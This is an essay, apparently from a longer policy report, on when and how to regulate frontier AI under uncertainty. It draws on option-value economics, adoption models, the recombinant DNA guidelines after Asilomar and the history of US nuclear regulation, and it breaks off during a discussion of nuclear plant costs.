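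In an invented example, a forest could become farmland worth 100 next year. The forest has an equal chance of being worth 200 or 20, so it is worth 110 on average. A planner who had to make a final choice today would keep the forest and expect 110. A planner who can wait to learn the forest's value will keep it if it is worth 200 and clear it if it is worth 20. The result is either 200 or 100, or 150 on average. The extra 40 is the option value, which the planner loses by clearing the forest today.

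The planner in this example does not dislike risk. Fisher (1997) explains in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that option value is the value of information to someone who is still free to use it. Without new information, there is no option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, points out that delay gains nothing if nothing more will be learned.

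Option value allows for irreversible steps that the strong precautionary principle might forbid. If the forest yields nothing this year, clearing it now is still right as long as the farm earns more than 50 in the meantime. A planner who ignored the chance to learn would have required only 10. Arrow and Fisher, quoted in Fisher and Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), likewise wrote that irreversibility reduces a project's benefits, which are then "balanced against costs in the usual way". The reduction may also be small. In a Costa Rican forest study described by the OECD, option value mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth.

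Regulation can also have effects that cannot be undone. In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998) gives the example of a power company required to install equipment to clean its smoke. If the pollution later proves harmless, the company can't get its money back. This is a reason to delay the rule, while lasting damage to nature is a reason to adopt it sooner.

In Pindyck's basic model, the cost of pollution fluctuates randomly, and the rule is permanent, with all its costs committed on the first day. With a discount rate of 4%, no upward trend and a volatility of 20% a year, his formula implies that the government should wait until the harm is twice the level at which an ordinary cost-benefit test would approve the rule. These assumptions fit a duty to test AI models poorly, because most of the cost of testing recurs each year and would stop if the duty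 were repealed. They would better fit a rule that forced companies to abandon half-built data centres.

When both the harm and the rule are hard to undo, theory alone does not determine when to act. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be the best climate policy if scientists learn fast and the climate changes slowly, but slow learning and a risk of sudden change favour early action. With realistic figures, acting early is usually better, but nobody has comparable figures for AI.

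### What the power to repeal is worth

The costs in this example are also invented. A government thinks there is a 0.2 chance that an AI risk is real. If it waits and the risk is real, the delay costs 150 in harm and late control. An early rule prevents that harm and costs 10 while the government finds out whether the risk is real. If the risk is not real, the government can repeal the rule, but a rule that cannot be repealed keeps burdening companies and costs 50 in total.

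| Choice | Cost if the risk is real | Cost if it is not | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 150 | 0 | 30 |
| Early rule, repealable | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Early rule, permanent | 10 | 50 | 42 |

If the risk is real, the government ends up with a rule under all three choices, so the table leaves out the later costs they share.

The repealable rule has the lowest expected loss, followed by waiting and then the permanent rule. Let *p* be the chance that the risk is real. Waiting has an expected loss of 150*p*, which exceeds the repealable rule's loss of 10 when *p* is above 1/15, or about 0.07. The permanent rule has an expected loss of 10*p* + 50(1 − *p*), which is less than 150*p* only when *p* is above 5/19, or about 0.26. If *p* is between 0.07 and 0.26, the government should therefore act early only if it can repeal the rule later. This example illustrates Collingridge's reason for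 preferring corrigible decisions.

A legal power to repeal a rule is not enough if nobody uses it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, cites earlier research showing that an option requires both a credible right and a real decision later. Suppose the government repeals the rule with probability *r* once it learns the risk is not real. The expected cost becomes 42 − 32*r*, which is lower than that of waiting only if *r* is above 0.375. A sunset clause, which ends a rule on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it, is one way to raise *r*.

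Likewise, promising to regulate later keeps that choice open only if the government will still be able to regulate once it knows more. If companies can block the later rule, or someone has already published the dangerous model's weights, the cost of waiting may be far above 150.

The early rule may also target the wrong thing. If it does, with probability *m*, it still costs 10 but leaves the expected harm of 30 in place, so the expected cost of the repealable rule is 10 + 30*m*. When the chance that the risk is real is 0.2, this is less than the 30 that waiting costs as long as *m* is below 2/3, so the government can accept quite a high chance of missing. If the chance is only 0.1, waiting costs 15 and the rule costs 10 + 15*m*, so *m* has to be below 1/3. Critics such as Ball and Leicht therefore have good reason to question whether rules target the right thing, especially for less likely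 dangers. A mis-aimed rule could also cost more if it persuaded people that the problem was under control.

### Learning from quiet years

The table is based on the assumption that the government will find out whether the risk is real. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), two economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), describe how a society might learn this over time. They built what they called a first model of how to regulate such technologies and released an early version in July 2023, the same month as the white paper on frontier AI.

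In their model, each sector of the economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses. If it does, a disaster would happen at an unpredictable time and damage every sector using the technology, with more damage the more capable the technology had become. Some of those sectors would then be unable to switch back.

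People learn from the absence of a disaster. Let *μ* be the belief that one is coming, and *λ* the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is. While nothing happens, the belief falls according to this equation:

d*μ*/d*t* = −*λμ*(1 − *μ*)

Suppose that *μ* starts at 0.2 and *λ* is 0.1. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, 200 are heading for a disaster, and in about 126 of those it strikes within ten years. After ten quiet years, people must be in one of the 74 remaining dangerous worlds or the 800 safe ones. The probability they assign to a disaster should therefore fall to 74 out of 874, or about 0.08. Acemoglu and Lensman use a rate of 0.05 in their illustration, at which the same fall takes twenty years.

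A planner who cares about the whole of society then decides when each sector should switch. Let *O* and *N* be the quality of the old and new technologies, which grow at rates *g* and *G*. Let *η* be the chance that the sector cannot switch back, *ρ* the rate at which the planner discounts the future, and *δ* the yearly damage as a multiple of what the sector produces with the new technology. If the new technology suits all sectors equally well, a sector should switch when

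*N* − *O* > *μλη* × [*O*/(*ρ* − *g*) + (*δ* − 1)*N*/(*ρ* − *G*)]

The left side is the extra output this year. On the right, *μλη* is the yearly chance that a disaster strikes and traps the sector. The bracket is the loss from being trapped, which is the output the old technology would have produced plus the amount by which the damage exceeds the new technology's output. Both losses continue indefinitely, so the formula sums them over all future years. The sectors where damage would be smallest switch first, and the others follow as *μ* falls.

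The formula also explains Acemoglu and Lensman's most surprising result, that a technology which improves faster should often spread more slowly. They set the discount rate *ρ* at 4% and compare growth rates of 2.6% and 3.8%. A net loss that starts at 1 a year adds up to about 71 in today's terms at the slower growth rate and 500 at the faster one, where the damage grows almost as fast as the planner discounts it. A short delay gives up relatively little in either case, since most of the benefits lie far in the future. Full adoption should take about 40 years at the slower rate and almost 60 at the faster one.

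Faster growth delays adoption in the sectors where a disaster would do the most damage, but not in every sector. The same condition implies that the first sectors should switch after about nine years with fast growth and eighteen with slow growth, because a rapidly improving technology is soon worth some risk. The delay also depends on the damage exceeding the technology's output, so that a trapped sector would be better off producing nothing. Where the damage is smaller, faster growth leads to faster adoption.

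The figure of almost 60 years is fragile because it comes from a growth rate just below the discount rate. At 4%, the sums become infinite and the model no longer works. The initial belief of 0.2 is also a guess, made by doubling the median answer about existential risk in a survey of AI experts.

The model assumes that the yearly chance of a disaster, if one is coming, never changes. That assumption also fails for frontier AI, because companies replace their AI systems within months. Ten safe years with systems that cannot design a virus are very little evidence about the safety of one that can. The model is more useful for a fixed ability that people gradually put to more uses. It also confines damage to the sectors that have adopted the technology, although a cyberattack that uses AI can hit a hospital that has never used it.

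The model's policy implications depend less on exact numbers. Companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage, so Acemoglu and Lensman would tax its use or temporarily ban it in the most dangerous sectors. They consider the AI Act's extra duties for high-risk uses similar, and want such policies updated as people learn more. The optimal tax eventually falls to zero only if *λ* is greater than *G*, which roughly means that people become reassured faster than the technology becomes more dangerous.

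### Learning from use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn at the same speed however many of them use the technology. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, calls this "lab learning" in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). He argues that much of the harm from AI will show up only in real use, so a government that delays AI also delays the evidence. His model replaces the steady flow of information with a chance of discovering harm that rises with the share of the economy using AI.

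This example of his model again uses invented numbers, with two periods and no discounting. In each period AI brings benefits of 100 if everyone uses it, and there is a 35% chance that it also does damage of 300. If half the economy uses a harmful AI in the first period, people have a 50% chance of discovering the harm, and if everyone uses it, they are certain to discover it. Laboratory research also has a 50% chance of discovering the harm, however many people use AI. The table gives the expected total benefit, assuming the government makes the best choice in the second period.

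| Use in the first period | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible | Lab learning, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | **30** |
| Half | 27.5 | **10** | 10 |
| All | **60** | −10 | −10 |

If people can stop using AI, it is best for everyone to start immediately. They expect to lose 5 in the first period, but they then know whether AI is harmful and keep it only if it is safe, which is worth 65 on average. If they can't stop, a trial on half the economy is better than using AI everywhere or nowhere. If the laboratory can supply the evidence, it is best to wait for it.

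Economists had argued about this distinction long before AI. Fisher and Hanemann accepted in 1985 that the case for some development is stronger when only development can provide the information, as when an oil company has to drill to find out how much oil there is. But they thought scientists could usually study environmental damage without causing it. They also pointed out that a small amount of development, such as a few exploratory wells, may provide enough information.

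Both kinds of learning matter for AI, and their relative importance depends on the harm. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well when real use resembles the test, as with medicines, and badly when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. A laboratory test alone could not have shown how ChatGPT would affect the way students work over several years. Limited testing was enough to show, without a public release, that Claude Mythos Preview could find serious security flaws, but it would not have been enough to show that the model was safe for everyone.

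Gans was mainly thinking of job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, which he describes as similar to the harms people feared from earlier information technology. His argument is persuasive for these harms, particularly when a company can withdraw the model. It does not apply to a pathogen or a loss of control, where trial and error is too dangerous.

In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2024) finds that making developers pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting a technology beforehand, partly because the prospect of paying influences what they choose to develop. But his main model assumes that the harm is at most twice the gain from a single step of innovation, which fits a faulty product better than a disaster no company could pay for.

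### A cap on the speed of scaling

The models by Gans and by Acemoglu and Lensman each leave out one way of learning. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), by Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, also economists at MIT, includes both. In their model, a company raises the level of its technology step by step and can never lower it. Each step up may reveal something about the dangers, and so may the passage of time. Some side effects appear only when the technology has reached a high level and enough time has passed.

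The company may know more than the regulator, and it may also care less than society about a bad outcome or gain more from a good one. The regulator can't directly observe the company's knowledge or incentives.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how fast it would scale the technology if it were in charge, using only its own information. It sets that pace as the maximum and revises it as new evidence arrives. The company may go more slowly.

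They prove two theorems about this cap. The first is that no other tax, limit or combination of the two gives society a better guaranteed result, meaning the result in the worst case across everything the company might know and every way its interests might differ from society's within the model. In that worst case the company knows nothing the regulator doesn't, so the regulator could do no better by running the company itself. If the company does know more and decides to slow down, society gains, because a company keener on risk than society will stop only for reasons that would have persuaded society to stop too.

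The second theorem applies when the technology has a finite number of levels. It states that, among policies with this guarantee, only the cap would never give the regulator a reason to replace it later. Other policies can offer the same guarantee at the start by adding payments that push the company towards the cap. But the regulator would later want to cancel those payments, because it would rather let a cautious company stop early. A company that foresaw the change could exploit it.

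This is the closest the economic models come to a rule that a government can adopt early and revise later, but several of its assumptions do not fit frontier AI. The model assumes there is only one company. When several companies are racing, one that sees a danger may carry on for fear that a rival will overtake it, so society can't count on its caution. The second theorem also assumes that the regulator's aims stay the same, but a new president may want a different policy.

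The biggest gap is how to set the cap. The regulator must estimate the probability that the technology is dangerous and the harm at each level, which is the information problem again. It must also measure the level, and training computation is only a rough proxy. The assumption that nobody can lower the level is reasonable for published weights but too pessimistic for a model that a company can withdraw. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

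They write that the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause "seems premature" in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and further scaling has taught people a great deal. As with SB 1047, the lack of harm is weak evidence that acting would have been wrong. What people learned from scaling is better evidence, because a pause would have delayed that learning. A fixed-length pause also differs from their cap, which would loosen or hold depending on what people learned.

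The group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the arrival of superintelligence, now proposes a much longer slowdown that would stretch the remaining development over perhaps a decade, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher in the group, argues that delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their theorems still hold if time lets people make the technology safer as well as learn about it.

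### A pause now or a pause later

Developers who plan to pause for safety research could do so now or wait until more capable models can help with the work. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares these options for a pause of fixed length. An early pause produces safety knowledge that reduces the danger at every later stage, but that knowledge may go out of date as models change. The paper finds that waiting can be better only if stronger models make the research more productive and early knowledge would have gone out of date. Even then, the extra risk before and during a later pause may outweigh the gain. If researchers learn at a constant rate and their results carry over to new models, pausing now is best.

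In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) sees less value in waiting. He considers only the interests of people alive today, and under many of the assumptions he tries, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He also warns that badly run pauses could do more harm than good. Part of the disagreement is about who is harmed by delay. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the benefits go on forever, so society loses little by waiting a few years. But someone with a fatal illness that a superintelligent system might cure could die during the delay.

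## Recombinant DNA: early rules that were later relaxed

In 1974 molecular biologists tried a pause in research on recombinant DNA, a new technique for splicing genes from one organism into another. Some of them feared it could turn a harmless microbe into a dangerous one, although nobody had yet come to harm. The US government issued strict rules for the research in 1976 and greatly relaxed them over the next six years. The case therefore tests whether officials will loosen an early rule once they know more.

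### A pause by agreement

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial DNA to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Another biologist telephoned to object that the result might grow in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and Berg put off that part of the experiment. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts the episode. Donald Fredrickson had to deal with the consequences after he became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, in 1975.

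By 1973 a new enzyme had made splicing DNA much easier, and the National Academy of Sciences asked Berg to lead a committee on the hazards. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment until somebody had assessed the danger. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would splice DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours, into bacterial or viral DNA. The committee could not enforce the pause, and many scientists disagreed with it, but Berg and Singer (1995) recall in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that everyone complied.

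About 150 people, nearly all of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what should follow. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end the pause without detailed restrictions. Others drew up elaborate rankings of danger with very little data. Fredrickson points out that the experiments they wanted to restrict were the ones that could have shown how dangerous the work was. On the third evening, lawyers told the scientists how courts and government departments might treat them after an accident, which made the scientists more determined to agree on something themselves. The next morning only four or five people voted against the organisers' statement.

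Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) concluded in the final version of *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that most of the work should go ahead behind suitable barriers and that a few experiments should wait. They wanted protection to be "greater at the beginning" and to change as people learned about the risks, with yearly meetings to reassess them. They also thought many hazards might prove smaller than they feared. Their approach was close to what Collingridge, in his book five years later, would call a corrigible decision.

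### Matching the barrier to the danger

NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976. NIH acknowledged in *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* that they were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes four levels of physical containment.

| Level | What the laboratory needed |
|---|---|
| P1 | The ordinary practices of a hospital microbiology laboratory |
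| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain operations and limits on who could enter |
| P3 | A separate area with air flowing inwards, so that microbes would not drift out |
| P4 | Airlocks, showers and airtight cabinets that scientists reached into through built-in gloves |

The organism itself provided a second barrier. Most researchers used K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli*, and ordinary K-12 counted as the lowest of three levels of biological containment. For the higher levels, biologists altered the bacteria so that they would die outside the laboratory, for example by making them depend on nutrients that are scarce in nature. *Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a draft with comments from a public hearing in February 1976, defines the middle level as requiring that no more than one bacterium in 100 million could keep the foreign gene alive under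 natural conditions.

Researchers looked up which combination of laboratory and organism each experiment required. Much of the risk ranking was educated guesswork. At Asilomar, for example, scientists had treated DNA from mammals as riskier than DNA from frogs because it was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people.

The draft also listed six classes of experiment that nobody should attempt yet. They involved DNA from highly dangerous microbes, genes for powerful toxins, more severe plant diseases, resistance to useful drugs, large-scale work with harmful products, and the release of engineered organisms into the environment.

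A committee at each university oversaw the work, and a national Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee advised NIH on the rules. A scientist who broke them risked losing a grant, and other federal agencies that funded research soon adopted the rules too. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that NIH should not regulate research it also paid for, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

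### Frozen rules, then quarterly changes

Fredrickson chose guidelines instead of legally binding regulations partly because they would be easier to revise. Yet he admits in an earlier account, *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, that the guidelines needed revising within six months and then stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years. NIH had not written a procedure for changing them, and his superiors insisted on reviews and hearings. In one lawsuit, opponents tried to block a study meant to measure the risk, which would have kept NIH from getting some of the evidence it needed. The court refused to block it in March 1978.

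The most important evidence came from a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, where experts agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not make it cause disease. Some of the evidence was older than the rules. Two British scientists had reported at Asilomar that K-12 was unlikely to pass its genes to other gut bacteria. The guidelines also cited studies in which people and calves swallowed large doses of K-12, which usually failed to settle in the gut. Fredrickson thought the molecular biologists should have consulted experts on infection before writing the rules. If he was right, part of the delay came from a failure to consult people who already knew a good deal, which is easier to fix than a lack of knowledge.

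The revised guidelines took effect in January 1979. They lowered the required containment for many experiments, exempted others and included a procedure for further change. Anyone could propose an amendment, and NIH had to publish it at least 30 days before the national committee discussed it in public. The director then made the decision. Talbot reports that NIH revised the guidelines about every three months from then until 1982.

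*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) lists the main changes. In January 1980, NIH lowered the containment requirements for some experiments with the *E. coli* strain K-12 and let many researchers notify only their local committee. In July 1981, it exempted research with K-12. About 80% of studies used that strain, so the exemption probably covered most of the field. Two leading biologists wanted to make the remaining rules voluntary, but in February 1982 NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them compulsory for institutions with NIH funding. By 1995, according to Berg and Singer, most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, and good high schools taught them.

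Relaxing the rules in steps also produced better evidence than keeping them strict would have. Years without an accident in sealed laboratories would have been little evidence of what would happen in ordinary ones, whereas scientists later did millions of experiments, many with hardly any restrictions. But the major revisions all loosened the rules, although the Asilomar scientists had expected to raise the risk ratings of some experiments as well as lower others. Nobody found out whether NIH could have tightened its guidelines once researchers were used to looser ones.

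### Congress, Cambridge and private companies

The guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money. By Talbot's count, members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, proposing measures that ranged from licences to a complete moratorium pending a risk assessment. Scientists lobbied hard against the bills, and none reached the floor of either house. A 1980 bill proposed only a visibility measure, requiring laboratories outside the guidelines to notify the government of their work. Congress took no action on that bill either.

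Companies could register with NIH voluntarily, and 51 had registered their safety committees by 1983, though this count doesn't show how many companies had not registered. Some also asked for approval before growing engineered bacteria in large volumes to make insulin and other drugs. The National Library of Medicine's history says that federal agencies compelled private laboratories to follow the guidelines, but Talbot, an NIH official writing at the time, describes a voluntary scheme.

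Some local governments imposed their own rules. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month pause on research requiring P3 or P4 laboratories at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It appointed a review board whose members included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business. None of the members knew anything about recombinant DNA. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH rules with a few additions, and the council agreed in February 1977. This is some evidence against the fear that ordinary people would have banned the work if asked.

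### The price of caution

Three of the four questions about each precedent have fairly clear answers for recombinant DNA. People knew very little in 1975 about how engineered organisms would behave. Control was concentrated because NIH paid for much of the work, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts research among the better-managed risks for similar reasons. Officials revised the rules, though they were slow to start. The fourth question, how much harm waiting would have done, is harder to answer.

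At the 1976 hearing, the biologist Robert Sinsheimer warned that engineered organisms would escape and that, unlike the pesticide DDT, they could not be stopped by ending production. If he had been right, a short delay would have been a small sacrifice to avoid permanent harm. But no such harm appeared, even after NIH relaxed the rules, so critics can reasonably call the restrictions a needless delay. Some researchers had to wait for scarce high-security laboratories. Berg and Singer recall that useful products arrived later than scientists had predicted at Asilomar, although they attribute this to experiments being harder than expected.

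Fredrickson defends the guidelines by arguing that they saved scientists from something worse. By 1976 the voluntary agreement was weakening, and opponents in several towns were threatening to get the research regulated or banned if no federal standard appeared. A sceptic could reply that the biologists' own letter had caused the alarm. By March 1977 Berg was unsure whether he would do the same again. When a television interviewer asked him, he replied, "I don't know what I would answer", according to Distillations, the magazine of the Science History Institute.

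By 1995 Berg was more confident. He and Maxine Singer, another Asilomar organiser, thought scientists' caution had benefited them by helping them avoid a restrictive national law. They recommended the same approach for other hazards, which governments often regulate only after a disaster or keep under strict rules long after the risk has proved small.

Fredrickson argues that to judge Asilomar fairly, we should ignore both the lack of later accidents and the many later discoveries, since nobody there could have known about either. By that standard the pause was sensible, but the long freeze is much harder to defend, because NIH knew by early 1977 that its rules needed changing.

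### What the scientists left out

Other critics object to who made the decisions and which dangers they considered. *Taking responsibility* (2025), an essay in *Science* by J. Benjamin Hurlbut of Arizona State University, argues that Asilomar's legacy lies less in its rules than in the idea that scientists should govern themselves. The group Science for the People objected to scientific self-governance at the time, in an open letter asking the conference to support continuing the pause until the public had a say. The participants never formally discussed the letter.

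The organisers deliberately left ethics out. Berg and Singer explain that time was short and that uses such as the genetic engineering of humans seemed too speculative. According to the historian Matthew Cobb, cited in Biosafety Now's *spineless again*, the organisers also kept biological weapons off the agenda. In June 1982 NIH's advisory committee declined to add a ban on weapons work because a 1972 treaty already prohibited it. The Soviet Union had joined that treaty but was secretly running a huge weapons programme. Conditions on American research grants could not have stopped that programme, but the biologists had considered only accidents, which were just part of the danger.

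NIH later gave outsiders more influence. From 1978, at least six of the national committee's 25 voting members had to have expertise in areas such as law, public attitudes or the environment, and each local committee needed two members from outside its institution. The complaint about self-regulation therefore applies more strongly to the conference than to the guidelines as they stood in 1979.

The argument returned in February 2025, when 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reports that an open statement supported by 49 organisations and 41 individuals challenged the democratic legitimacy of any policy the meeting might propose. This time the agenda included weapons and AI, as the Science History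 Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference* records.

The participants also discussed organisms intended for use outside the laboratory. Greenfieldboyce (2025), reporting for NPR, gives the example of engineered bacteria that would live in concrete and repair its cracks. John Marken, a researcher at Caltech, told her that scientists fifty years ago had assumed their recombinant DNA would stay inside the laboratory. AI companies usually intend to release their models, so containment would protect the public only during development and testing.

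### Asilomar as a model for AI

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held an AI conference at Asilomar, where participants drew up 23 principles for the field. The institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause quoted those principles. Like Berg's committee, the letter's signatories wanted experts to use the pause to agree on safety measures.

The laboratories did not pause. The biologists who signed the 1974 letter had promised to stop the experiments they were asking others to stop, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the 2023 letter. Critics of the 2023 letter, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, thought it focused on imagined future systems and neglected harm that AI companies were already causing. Critics of Asilomar had made a similar complaint about its narrow agenda.

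Graded containment has carried over to AI more successfully. Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, first published in 2023, includes AI Safety Levels loosely modelled on biosafety levels, the modern equivalent of P1 to P4. The company applies stronger safeguards to models with more dangerous abilities.

NIH's means of enforcement would not work as well for frontier AI. Private investors fund most frontier models, so their developers are in much the same position as the companies that NIH could only invite to register. A government would need a law or other leverage, such as its own contracts, to bind these developers.

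Biologists in the 1970s were also fierce rivals, but they competed for credit and had to publish to get it. Anyone who ignored the pause would have had to hide the results or admit breaking the pause. An AI company can profit from a model it uses privately, without telling anyone how it trained the model or what the model can do.

NIH could relax its rules so quickly partly because most laboratories used the same strain of bacteria, K-12. Once experts were satisfied that K-12 was safe, that finding covered about four-fifths of studies. AI models change too quickly for one safety finding to cover as much. A regulator could still exempt models up to a level of ability that had proved safe, as NIH exempted K-12, while keeping stricter rules for the newest ones.

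## Nuclear power: early commitment to a design and to its regulation

Early control did not keep nuclear power easy to change. The American government controlled it more tightly than NIH ever controlled gene splicing, and did so before anyone had built a power station. Yet by 1980 it was Collingridge's leading example of a technology that had become very hard to redirect. American nuclear regulation later became hard to change too, and people on both sides of the AI debate now cite it.

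### An agency with two jobs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) a near-monopoly on nuclear technology, mainly to protect weapons secrets. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), written for the agency that now regulates American reactors, describes how officials' fear that the Soviet Union would win a "nuclear power race" led Congress to let private companies build reactors in 1954. Under the new act, the AEC had to encourage these companies and protect the public from radiation while continuing to make weapons.

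AEC officials worried about strict rules. In 1955 one commissioner, Willard Libby, feared that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". The AEC approved each plant in two steps. A company could start building once the AEC had "reasonable assurance" that the plant would be safe, and could settle the remaining questions before it applied for a licence to operate. This gave everyone time to learn, but by the second step the company had already paid for the plant, so refusing the licence would have been very expensive.

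In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a more complex and less familiar type, within 30 miles of Detroit. The AEC's outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that nobody had enough information to be sure it could run there safely. The AEC's chairman had already planned to attend the groundbreaking ceremony. The commissioners granted a "conditional" permit by three votes to one, and the AEC refused to give the governor of Michigan the experts' report. Ten years later some of the reactor's fuel melted, but the accident did not harm the public.

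Companies also wanted protection from lawsuits. Private insurers would cover at most $60 million per reactor, and General Electric threatened to stop work on one plant unless Congress acted. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover and capped liability at the combined $560 million. Nobody could estimate the damage from a serious accident, so Senator Clinton Anderson chose the $500 million figure rather arbitrarily. The cap reduced one of the main incentives for companies to take care. Congress passed the act for ten years but has repeatedly extended it, most recently in 2024, to 2065.

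### A submarine reactor on land

In *Nuclear Power Reactors*, the economist Robin Cowan (1990) explains how light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant, came to dominate. The US Navy adopted them for its submarines and then spent a great deal of money developing them. The first large American civilian plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, grew out of a naval project for an aircraft carrier. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had wanted to do more research first but was overruled.

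Nobody had shown that light water was the best choice for power stations. A 1954 summary of cost studies listed the cheapest light-water design at 6.4 mills (0.64 cents) per kilowatt-hour, a fast breeder at 6.5 and a sodium-cooled design at 10.3. According to the summary, even the gap between 6.4 and 10.3 might lie within the margin of uncertainty.

Light water won because builders learn from each plant. One study that Cowan cites estimated that the first completed plant cut the cost of later ones by 12%, and the second by another 4%. A utility would sensibly choose a design that several companies had already built over one that nobody had tried, which put the untried design even further behind. Even if every buyer chose reasonably, the industry could end up with an inferior technology. Economists call this lock-in, and it is one way a technology becomes entrenched.

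The evidence is mixed on whether light water is inferior, as Cowan believes. Its reliability looks much better when averaged by country, though still not as good as that of the heavy-water reactors developed in Canada. The evidence for lock-in is stronger. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reports that pressurised-water reactors, a light-water type, still dominate the plants under construction.

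The Navy made its choice while the state still had its monopoly, so early control did not prevent this commitment and probably helped cause it. Secrecy kept private companies from developing alternatives, and the only large customer wanted a reactor for ships. Later subsidies for European buyers covered only reactor types tested in the United States. Genus and Stirling infer from Collingridge's work that governments should avoid favouring one technology in this way.

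### Large plants before small ones had run

In 1963 General Electric offered to build a 515-megawatt plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price of $66 million. It expected to lose money but hoped to create a market, and it succeeded. American utilities bought four reactors in 1965 and 31 in 1967.

The new plants were also much larger. Cowan reports that in 1968 no light-water reactor above 200 megawatts had run for a year, but the average reactor ordered that year was 926 megawatts. By the time Oyster Creek started up in 1969, the AEC had permitted 38 larger plants, so any lesson from running it would have come too late for them. This delay in learning, along with the plants' size and cost, made nuclear power Collingridge's model of an inflexible technology.

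The larger plants created a new safety problem. Engineers had relied on the containment building around the reactor to hold in radiation even if the core melted. In 1967 an AEC task force accepted that the molten core of a large reactor might break through the building. The public's safety then depended on emergency cooling, which nobody had tested at full scale. The AEC was moving money from such tests to breeder research. In small experiments in 1970 and 1971, about 90% of the emergency water escaped before reaching the simulated core. The model core was only nine inches long, so the results proved little about real reactors, but the AEC tried to keep them from the public and even from its oversight committee in Congress.

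Early regulation of nuclear power was therefore strict about who could own the technology, but not about safety. The state let companies build large plants before anyone had answered basic safety questions. The AEC had the legal power to stop them but was unwilling to use it because it wanted the industry to grow.

Many of the stricter rules came later, when dozens of plants were already under construction. In 1971 the AEC proposed cutting the limits on routine radiation releases about a hundredfold, although most plants already released only a few percent of what the existing limits allowed. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974 and gave its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). After half the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the NRC tightened its rules, including those on operator training and evacuation plans. As of 1986, utilities had ordered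 no new plants since 1978, the year before the accident.

### What made American reactors expensive

Pielke reports in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that American plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, but by the late 1970s the same types routinely needed 150 to 200. Costs rose from about $1,000 per kilowatt to nearly $11,000.

Regulation was clearly part of the reason costs rose. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) cites government-commissioned data in which indirect costs, such as engineering and supervision, account for 72% of the cost increase from 1976 to 1987. The data link most of the rise to "accountability type requirements", including regulatory reviews, inspection and testing. But that category also includes project control and design review, which a careful builder would have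 paid for anyway.

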